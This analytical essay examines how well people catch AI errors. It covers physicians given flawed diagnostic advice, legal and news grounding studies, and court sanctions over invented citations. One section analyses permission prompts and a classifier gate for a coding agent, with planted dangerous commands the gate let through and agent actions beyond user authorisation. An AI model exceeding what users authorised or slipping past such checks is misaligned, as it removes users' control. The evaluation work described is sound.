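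Those averages understate the damage from bad advice, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the second group scored about 62% on the other three, 23 points lower than with good advice. The same calculation suggests that physicians still put the right diagnosis first in about six in ten flawed cases. Some rejected the advice, and others probably never read it, since NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

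Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, not a bias peculiar to automation. A respected colleague or a misprinted textbook might mislead a physician just as easily. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same wrong advice and telling only one of them that it came from a machine. Qazi and colleagues didn't do this, so the objection is a good one. Even if it is correct, the gate is no safer, because the patient still gets the wrong diagnosis. But if the problem is ordinary trust in a plausible source, warning people about machines may help less than giving them a quick way to check the facts.

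The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse for physicians than no advice or only less helpful than good advice. The advice in the flawed group would have lowered scores by about 7 points if unaided physicians had scored 80%, but raised them by about 13 points if unaided physicians had scored 60%, even though the model was wrong half the time.

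No clinic would knowingly use a model that was wrong in half of its cases, so the missing unaided score is also needed to work out how often a model can be wrong and still help. Suppose again that unaided physicians score 80%, and that assisted ones score 85% with good advice and 62% with bad advice. The model then raises the average score if fewer than about one in five of its recommendations are wrong. If the unaided score were lower, the model could be wrong more often and still help on average, although some patients would be harmed by errors their physician would not have made alone.

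An earlier trial by the same group is weak evidence that physicians given flawed advice may still do better than those without a model. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians who could use a model averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those who had only conventional resources. If unaided physicians in the later trial had also scored about 43%, the flawed-advice group would have scored much higher than them. But the two trials can't be compared directly, because the error-free group in the later trial scored more than 13 points higher than the assisted physicians in the earlier one. The cases, the physicians or the quality of the advice probably differed.

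Experiments with planted errors may exaggerate how readily physicians adopt a model's views in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real clinics. To check for copying, the researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes whether the physicians had received the chatbot's report. They did little better than chance, which they took as compelling evidence against direct adoption. The result suggests that physicians weren't pasting in whole reports, but if the model and the physician usually agreed, adopted conclusions would look much like independent ones. The comparison also doesn't show what physicians did when a report was wrong.

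Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake by rejecting good advice, and the Kenyan officers made both mistakes. Medical Economics describes an argument that people often override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and that highly trained experts do this most. Review by such people may catch more errors, but it also rejects many correct answers.

### What helped reviewers

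One way to help reviewers is to show them how the model reached its answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in the advice.

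Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were right 7.2 points more often than those who saw the plain diagnosis and 9.7 points more often than those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors.

Better advice probably accounts for part of the improvement. The model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. In the list format, the first diagnosis was right in 65% of cases. A radiologist who copied every answer would therefore have scored 5 points higher with the reasoning than with the plain diagnosis, which is most of the 7.2-point difference. To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers would have to give each group the same diagnoses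 and vary only the text around them.

The size of the benefit also depends on the analysis. When Spitzer and colleagues accounted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage over the plain diagnosis was no longer statistically significant. When they accounted for decision time and the length of the texts, the advantage over no AI fell to 4.6 points. The second adjustment may hide some of the real benefit, because an explanation can work by getting people to spend longer on a case. The finding is promising, but the 12.2 points shouldn't be attributed to explanations alone.

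Another option is to change whether the reviewer or the model gives an opinion first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 clinicians either to see the model's analysis before giving their own or to answer first and revise afterwards. In both groups, the system then showed where the clinician and the model agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis.

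Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second and 75% with conventional resources only. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, scores were 8.9 points higher when the AI went first, a statistically significant difference.

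The 75% came from the clinicians' first answers, and the 82% came from the same clinicians' revisions with the AI's help. Some of the rise may therefore have come from taking a second look rather than from the AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the revisions raised scores in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%.

Another drawback of letting the clinician answer first is that the model is given that answer and may copy it. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, and 3% of the time when the model did. An analysis influenced by the clinician's answer is less likely to expose mistakes in it. A simple solution would be to have both answer before either is shown the other's work.

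Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes experiments in which people, including physicians, deferred more to a model when they saw its recommendation first. Explanations shown first had a particularly strong effect. Everett and colleagues' results can be reconciled with this if the AI's advice in their trial was mostly good. The model alone scored at least as well as the clinicians, so those who deferred to it would usually have gained. With planted errors, the same deference would have lowered their scores. A hospital therefore can't choose the best order without knowing how often the model is wrong in cases that its clinicians would get right.

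A third approach is to direct reviewers' attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from the group that ran the Pakistani trials, tested this with 72 physicians. They diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. The ratings were averaged from three models of different families.

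Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence that a design change can help people handle flawed advice, but the errors were planted, which may have made them unusually easy for other models to detect. If a model instead makes a mistake because the medical literature is misleading, three other models trained on the same literature may all approve it. The cue would then make the reviewer more confident in the mistake.

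### Permission prompts for coding agents

Reviewers of coding agents make far more decisions than physicians checking messages. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes software, runs commands and changes files on a user's computer. It originally asked for permission before acting by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%.

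Many users stop reviewing individual actions as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's researchers think that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

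That explanation is plausible, but not all interruptions are safety checks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more guidance. People who reach 750 sessions are unusually keen users, so some of the difference may have been there from the start. And an interruption can come too late if the agent has already deleted something the user can't restore.

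Anthropic suggests that a 97% approval rate means many users are clicking without reading. The rate alone can't establish that, because reviewers of very different quality can produce it. Suppose three people each review 1,000 actions and reject 30:

| Invented example | Dangerous actions among the 1,000 | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful reviewer | 30 | 30 | 0 |
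| Someone who rejects prompts at random | 30 | About 1 | About 29 |
| A nervous reviewer of a safe agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three gates approve 97% of the agent's proposed actions. The first works perfectly, the second is nearly useless, and the third only causes delay. Even a 100% approval rate would be correct if the agent never proposed anything dangerous. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know which actions were dangerous and what the reviewer did with them.

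Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to test whether people reject dangerous commands when asked to approve them. During a coding session, each tester saw one permission prompt in which the researchers had replaced the command with a clearly dangerous one. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

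The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose by approving a bad command. Developers who are responsible for a company's database might catch more bad commands, but they would have to catch them several times as often for the gate to stop even half. They may also see many more prompts in a day than the testers did.

Anthropic also tested auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most permission prompts and blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. It would have stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, so using both checks would have raised the total only to 943. However, these commands were designed to be clearly dangerous, and the classifier does less well on subtler ones. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, it missed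 17%.

Data from real use point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode's percentage would be lower even if it prevented no harm.

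Anthropic has a commercial interest in letting its agent work without interruptions, and it designed these comparisons itself. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) nevertheless found the main conclusion convincing, and wrote that constant requests for approval clearly don't produce safe behaviour. But he pointed out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists prompt injection.

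Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. Reviewers may do this better when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. They were willing to disagree with the agent, but they may have rejected a plan because it was dangerous, inefficient or not what they had in mind. Researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in the plans to find out whether people catch more of them than in individual requests.

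## Answers tied to sources in legal research and news

A reviewer can check an answer faster when it comes with its sources. A lawyer who gets a link to a judgment can read it instead of researching the point again. Companies that ground their products in sources hope that the model will make fewer mistakes and that people will find the remaining ones more easily.

### How grounding works

Most grounded products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Suppose a lawyer asks whether an employer must make allowances for an employee whose disability makes commuting difficult. The software searches a legal database, often by converting the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looking for documents with similar numbers. It then gives the model the question and the passages that seem most relevant. The model writes an answer based on those passages, and the software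 shows links to the source documents.

Without the search, the model has to rely on what it retained from training. RAG lets it use retrieved documents as well, but the search can still return the wrong documents, and the model can misinterpret the right ones.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found such failures in commercial legal products. Sometimes the search returned the wrong document. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but unrelated term. A document can also be on the right topic but no longer state the law. The same product presented a Californian rule on vehicle searches as valid and cited the judgment that had overturned it.

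In other cases the model had the right document but misread it. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research reported that a court had recognised players' rights in the things they created in the game *Second Life*, but the passage described a promise made by the company being sued.

A citation can also be real without supporting the claim. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that someone else had decided. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error.

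### A test of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, assembled 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't pick the ones the products got wrong. The set included bar exam questions, questions about recent or regional differences in the law, questions about simple facts of cases, and 22 questions with a false premise. Between March and May 2024, the researchers put the questions to three products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate American legal research, and to GPT-4, which was given no documents.

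The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or a correct statement without a citation. Another grader independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
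|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | About 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | About 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | About 18% | Nearly half |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but for Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI this was in large part because they answered fewer questions. When they did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, which probably explains why it left so many questions without a complete answer.

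The comparison also can't isolate the effect of grounding. The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to guess, and the commercial products differed from GPT-4 in more than their access to documents. A cleaner experiment would give one model the same instructions with and without the retrieved passages.

Later writers sometimes compare the 17% to 33% range with an older finding that general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of legal questions. The older study used different questions, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of grounding either.

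The products made errors for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and faulty reasoning to 28%, while for Westlaw the figures were 20% and 61%. Better search would therefore help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, whose model often drew the wrong conclusion from a relevant document. Westlaw also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

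The vendors mainly disagree with these results over what counts as a hallucination. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". After the test, the company released a new version and said its promise was "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucinations. This appears to mean that the links lead to real documents. A Thomson Reuters executive also seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations.

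Invented cases and misdescribed ones are different problems, and a lawyer can discover a misdescription by reading the case. But the vendors' definition is too narrow to show that a product is safe. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet that definition even if it linked to the same famous judgment in every answer.

The researchers chose difficult questions because lawyers most need research tools for those, and they don't present 17% to 33% as the rate in everyday use. Thomson Reuters could have helped with a broader test, but it refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research and granted it only after the first results were published.

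These products are now more than two years old. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quoted the range as the rate at which legal RAG systems hallucinate, but the range describes three products in the spring of 2024. Newer evidence is scarce. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI are slow to produce and that each covers particular tools and tasks in a rapidly changing field.

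### Newer legal tools

The newer tests still find serious errors. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested products that survey the law across all American states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people start a business while receiving benefits. Westlaw's product answered 58% of them correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering yes to every question would have scored 50%, and a basic RAG system from earlier research scored 66%.

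Westlaw's product found 91% of the laws in the official answer key, but half of its yes answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the laws. A missed law is harder for a lawyer to catch than a wrong yes answer, because the tool gives no citation that would lead the lawyer to it.

These scores may understate the tools' accuracy. Westlaw accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to shorten the background to each question. The answer key, which government lawyers had compiled over several months, also had omissions. Correcting them raised the accuracy of STARA, a research tool some of the researchers had helped develop, from 83% to 92%. They didn't make the same corrections for the commercial products, so some of their answers marked wrong may also have been correct.

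Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested what models do when the correct ruling is missing from the options. Each model read a passage from a court opinion and chose which of several rulings the passage was citing. In 1,670 items, Demir had replaced the correct ruling with a similar one and added the option "none of these". Six general-purpose models chose a wrong ruling in 38% to 86% of those items.

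A RAG system is in the same position when its search fails, so better search may not be enough. The software also needs to detect when it has found nothing suitable. Most of the models in this test were cheap, fast versions, and those that could reason all ran at a low reasoning setting. Stronger models might abstain more often. Wrong citations fell by half when answers were accepted only if a second, specialised model agreed, an early sign that automated citation checkers could help.

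### Law students with and without grounding

Users may catch a tool's mistakes, which tests of the tool alone don't measure. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested people and tools together in a randomised trial. Upper-level law students completed six legal tasks with Vincent AI, which grounds its answers in legal sources, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI.

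Both tools improved the quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. The reasoning model added depth to the students' analysis, and Vincent AI, according to the paper, "avoids introducing more hallucinations".

The strength of that last finding depends on how many invented sources appeared in each group's work. Empirical Economics of AI's *Schwarcz AI-Powered Lawyering 2025* lists 127 participants. If they all finished six tasks, split evenly across conditions, each condition produced about 254 pieces of work. As a hypothetical example, graders might have found two invented sources in one group's work and six in another's. A gap at least that large would appear in about 29% of trials even if the true rates were equal. Even a group with no invented sources in 254 pieces of work could have a true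 rate of about one in 85.

The trial is therefore better evidence that the tools save time than that grounding prevents invented sources. The two AI groups also used different systems, so grounding was not the only difference between them. The students were doing an exercise, so their mistakes could not harm a client or lead to a court penalty.

### News assistants

Grounding suits news because a model can't have learned in training what happened this morning. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories, in six languages, over two weeks in February 2026. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 89% to 97% with web search and 51% to 61% without it.

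This is the clearest evidence in either field that grounding reduces errors, because the researchers switched search on and off in the same systems. But the size of the benefit is partly due to the multiple-choice format, which makes the model pick an answer. In an ordinary chat it might give no answer, which is usually less harmful than a wrong one. Even with search, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points on average when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

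Most of the remaining errors came from the search. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that in 39% of wrong answers the chatbot found no sufficiently relevant content, and in 33% it used a related source with different facts. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but a chatbot found an English-language page that put the share at 10–12% and answered 10%. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, and chatbots answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet.

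The chatbots did much worse when the researchers added a subtle falsehood to a question. Scores for four leading models fell from between 88% and 96% to between 19% and 70%. The legal tools, by contrast, were most accurate on questions with a false premise. This may be because many of those premises were plainly wrong, while the falsehoods in the news test were small changes to real events.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the largest study of news assistants, found at least one significant problem in 45% of their answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had a major problem with accuracy.

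Gemini accounts for much of the 45% total. It had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The total also combines different kinds of problem. For example, crediting a true statement to the wrong broadcaster may damage the broadcaster's reputation without misleading the reader about the event.

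The assistants seem to have improved. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the share of answers about BBC news with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37%. Neither figure measures the effect of grounding, because the studies did not test assistants without search. The graders also worked for news organisations that compete with the assistants for readers.

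### Did web search spread more false claims?

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, argues that web search made chatbots worse at handling falsehoods. Each round of its *AI False Claims Monitor* tests chatbots on ten false claims circulating online. Analysts put each claim to every chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumes it is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. They record whether the chatbot debunked the claim, repeated it or gave no useful answer.

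In *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, non-answers fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributed the increase in false claims to chatbots having stopped declining questions and begun drawing on an internet that propagandists had deliberately filled with falsehoods.

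Results from other rounds make that comparison less convincing. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* gives the counts for an early round, and NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives those for July 2025.

| Round | Repeated the false claim | No useful answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monthly round, 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
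| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The rate rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as in the whole year that NewsGuard highlighted. Web search had spread well before then, so it probably doesn't explain the jump. If NewsGuard had compared the first round with July 2025 instead, it could have reported that false claims fell by a third while non-answers almost disappeared.

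The choice of claims probably explains much of the variation. A round with ten chatbots produces 300 responses about only ten claims, so one unusually convincing falsehood can affect a tenth of the results. NewsGuard chooses claims that are spreading in the month of the audit, and some appear before any reliable outlet has debunked them.

The drop in non-answers can explain only part of the increase in repeated false claims between August 2024 and August 2025. In 2024 the chatbots answered 69 of every 100 prompts and repeated a false claim in 18 of those answers, an error rate of 26%. If they had answered every prompt at that rate, they would have repeated 26 false claims per 100 prompts, but in August 2025 they repeated 35. Either their answers got worse, the prompts they had previously declined were harder than the rest, or the 2025 claims were harder.

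Debunks also increased, from 51 to 65 per 100 prompts. Compared with giving no answer, repeating a false claim harms users and debunking it helps them. With 17 more false claims and 14 more debunks per 100 prompts, users were better off only if the average debunk helped at least 1.2 times as much as the average false claim harmed. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged that its broader failure rate, which also counts non-answers, had fallen from 49% to 35%.

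Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) noted that between the audits, developers had given chatbots web access and updated them to decline fewer prompts. Perplexity provides a rough way to separate the effects of these changes, because it already used web search in 2024. The Decoder reports that it debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of those tested a year later. Gaining web search can't explain that decline, though a change in what Perplexity's search found might. Each round used only 30 prompts per chatbot, so differences in the claims tested could also account for much of the decline.

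Search plausibly exposes chatbots to planted falsehoods, but the audits don't establish that it made them repeat more falsehoods. To test this, NewsGuard could put the same claims to the same chatbots with search on and off, as Suzgun and colleagues did with ordinary news. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, because it supplies data to AI companies and cites the 35% figure to promote its own AI product.

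NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found a lower rate in January 2026, but 11 chatbots still repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. A third of the prompts in these audits come from someone trying to produce misinformation, so the rate is probably lower for people who want the truth.

A July 2026 test came closer to those people's experience and compared chatbots with ordinary search engines. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on 15 false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the story was true. Six chatbots with web access debunked the story about three-quarters of the time.

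*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots completely failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 responses (7%), while four search engines failed in 18 of 120 searches (15%). NPR's standard was generous to the search engines, which passed if even one relevant link on the first page did not repeat the falsehood uncritically, though a real user might never have opened that link.

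Many people who don't ask a chatbot will use a search engine instead so, given this result, a chatbot that is wrong 7% of the time may leave its users better informed than they would be without it. But 15 stories are a small sample, and a Google spokesperson objected that the questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use.

Grounding worked better in some products than in others. The AI summaries that search engines display above their links failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories. Microsoft described Bing's summaries as grounded in search results, but they failed to debunk most of the stories they covered.

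Accuracy also depends on the available sources. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of other false stories. But the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave it misinformation about false claims both before and after it had written about those claims.

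### Trust and checking

Even when grounding reduces errors, citations may reassure people enough that they check less and miss more of the errors that remain. If users used to catch half of a model's errors, and grounding halves the errors but users stop checking, the same number go unnoticed as before.

None of these studies measured whether citations have that effect, though automation bias makes it plausible. Two related findings don't isolate the influence of citations either. According to Stanford HAI, about half of the American adults who get news from chatbots have seen something they thought was wrong, and roughly a third found it hard to tell what was true. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) cites a systematic review suggesting that health misinformation seems more credible when AI writes it than when people do.

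Citations can make checking easier, but thorough checking still takes time. Magesh and colleagues argue that a lawyer must either verify every statement, which uses up much of the time the tool saved, or accept an unknown risk. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that Westlaw's and LexisNexis's AI tools often cited real cases that did not support the tools' answers. Lawyers can confirm within seconds that a case exists, but they have to read it to find this kind of error.

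Some statements have no source to check. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that nearly one in nine claims in Google's search summaries had no support in the cited pages. If unsupported claims were spread at random, 45% of summaries with five claims would contain at least one. NPR reported that only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated and the rest lacked citations.

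Westlaw's product sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product was designed to suppress citations to cases marked as bad law. This would remove the link that a lawyer needed to discover the error.

No study here followed clients or readers to find out whether a wrong answer had hurt them. The trial with law students came closest, because it measured finished work rather than a model's output. Court records show that some errors do end up in filings. Demir points to a public tracker of 933 court matters in which someone cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support. That count includes filings prepared with ungrounded chatbots, and nobody knows how many correct filings lawyers prepared with the same tools.

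An incident can be recorded as harm without evidence that anyone was hurt. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, classified the chatbot behaviour in NewsGuard's audit as harm to communities. The false answers counted in that audit went to NewsGuard's own analysts.

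## Court rules against invented citations

In 2023 two New York lawyers defended a client's injury claim against the airline Avianca with a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the judge and the airline's lawyers questioned the decisions, the two stood by them at first and submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000, according to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about such errors. He also made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

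Since that case, *Mata v. Avianca*, many American courts have adopted policies on the use of AI. Most try to ensure that somebody looks up each citation before a judge has to rely on it.

### What Rule 11 already required

In federal court, that duty long predates ChatGPT. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, any lawyer or self-represented person who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. Castel wrote in *Mata* that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

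The rule doesn't mention AI, but it still applies, because a lawyer who cites a case without looking it up has made no reasonable inquiry, whether the case came from a chatbot or a colleague. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) cites three cases, including *Mata*, as proof that courts can punish unchecked inventions under existing duties. But in *United States v. Cohen*, the court declined to impose sanctions because it had not found bad faith.

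### Disclosure, certification, bans and fines

Some courts and judges now require filers to disclose that they used AI, and others require them to certify that somebody checked the AI's output. Judge Brantley Starr of Texas issued an early certification order in May 2023, a few weeks before the *Mata* fine. It required lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a person had checked the AI's text against a traditional source.

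Judge Michael Newman of Ohio went further and banned lawyers from using AI to prepare filings, with an exception for legal databases and internet search engines. Both kinds of product now have AI built in, so the exception allows a lot of AI use.

Newer rules tend to govern the citations in a filing rather than the tool used to write it. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Demir lists two similar proposals. In Texas, people who sign filings would state that the citations, quotations and accounts of earlier rulings are not fabricated. The State Bar of California proposes to add a duty to verify citations to its rule on honesty towards courts.

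Federal appeals courts have taken different approaches. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, considered a certification rule for all its cases and decided against it, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The Ninth Circuit, on the west coast, required certification from a single firm for two years after its lawyers filed false citations. It also fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before the court for six months.

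The largest penalties have grown much larger since *Mata*. In March 2026 a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record (OPB, *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, 2026). But Vaquill found 587 American cases involving lawyers in Charlotin's database in October 2026, and only 158 of them recorded a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment among those 158 was $3,000, less than the fine in *Mata*.

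Fines may have become less common as a share of cases. Of the 524 American cases that Langham (2026) counted for 2025, 97 (19%) led to a monetary sanction and 59 (11%) to a disciplinary referral. Of the 668 counted for 2026 up to late July, 58 (9%) led to a monetary sanction and 21 (3%) to a referral. Delay probably explains some of the difference, since courts can take months to settle a penalty. In the Oregon case, for example, the court issued one order in December 2025 and another in March 2026.

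Courts can also respond very differently to similar mistakes. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge removed a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case over fictitious citations and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a case in which an appeals court only reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", over the objection of a judge who wanted sanctions.

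Penalties vary partly because of what lawyers do after someone spots the error. The Fifth Circuit fined one lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Large penalties therefore partly punish a cover-up, which gives lawyers a reason to confess quickly but less reason to check citations beforehand.

### How a case enters the database

Charlotin, a researcher at the Paris business school HEC, adds a case when a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on invented material. An accusation by the other side usually isn't enough, although Charlotin makes some exceptions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. An entry may record only a warning. A few entries don't involve citations. In one, an electoral court fined a Brazilian lawyer over a petition that came with a fable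 co-written with ChatGPT.

The database held 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025), about 712 by late December (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 1,455 by 17 May 2026. Demir cites 2,203 cases in autumn 2026. The latest count, from 23 November, is 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

A running total like this can only rise, even if the problem is shrinking. New cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by 23 November, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. He told Robert that better AI models and tools were largely responsible for the decline.

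The decline may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin adds some cases to the database late. Of the 2,203 cases that Demir cites, 1,264 date from 2026 and 939 from earlier years. But the database held only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 of the older ones after that. If he finds cases from 2026 with a similar delay, the counts for the third and fourth quarters will rise. The fall from the first quarter to the second is more reliable, but it is only 6%.

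### Why the count can rise when a rule works

A court's rule on checking citations aims at only one of the factors that determine how many cases Charlotin records:

recorded cases = filings × share drafted with AI × share of those with an invented citation × share left unchecked × share caught × share written up

Suppose a court adopts a rule that halves the share of filings left unchecked. Suppose also that, over the next two years, people file more documents, use AI for more of them, and get better at spotting fake citations.

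| | Before the rule | Two years later, with the rule | Two years later, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings | 100,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Share drafted with AI | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Share of those with an invented citation | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share left unchecked | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| **Flawed filings that reach the court** | **300** | **540** | **1,080** |
| Share caught | 40% | 50% | 50% |
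| Share written up | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Recorded cases** | **60** | **135** | **270** |

The rule halves one factor and keeps 540 flawed filings out of court. Recorded cases still more than double because the other factors together grow 4.5-fold.

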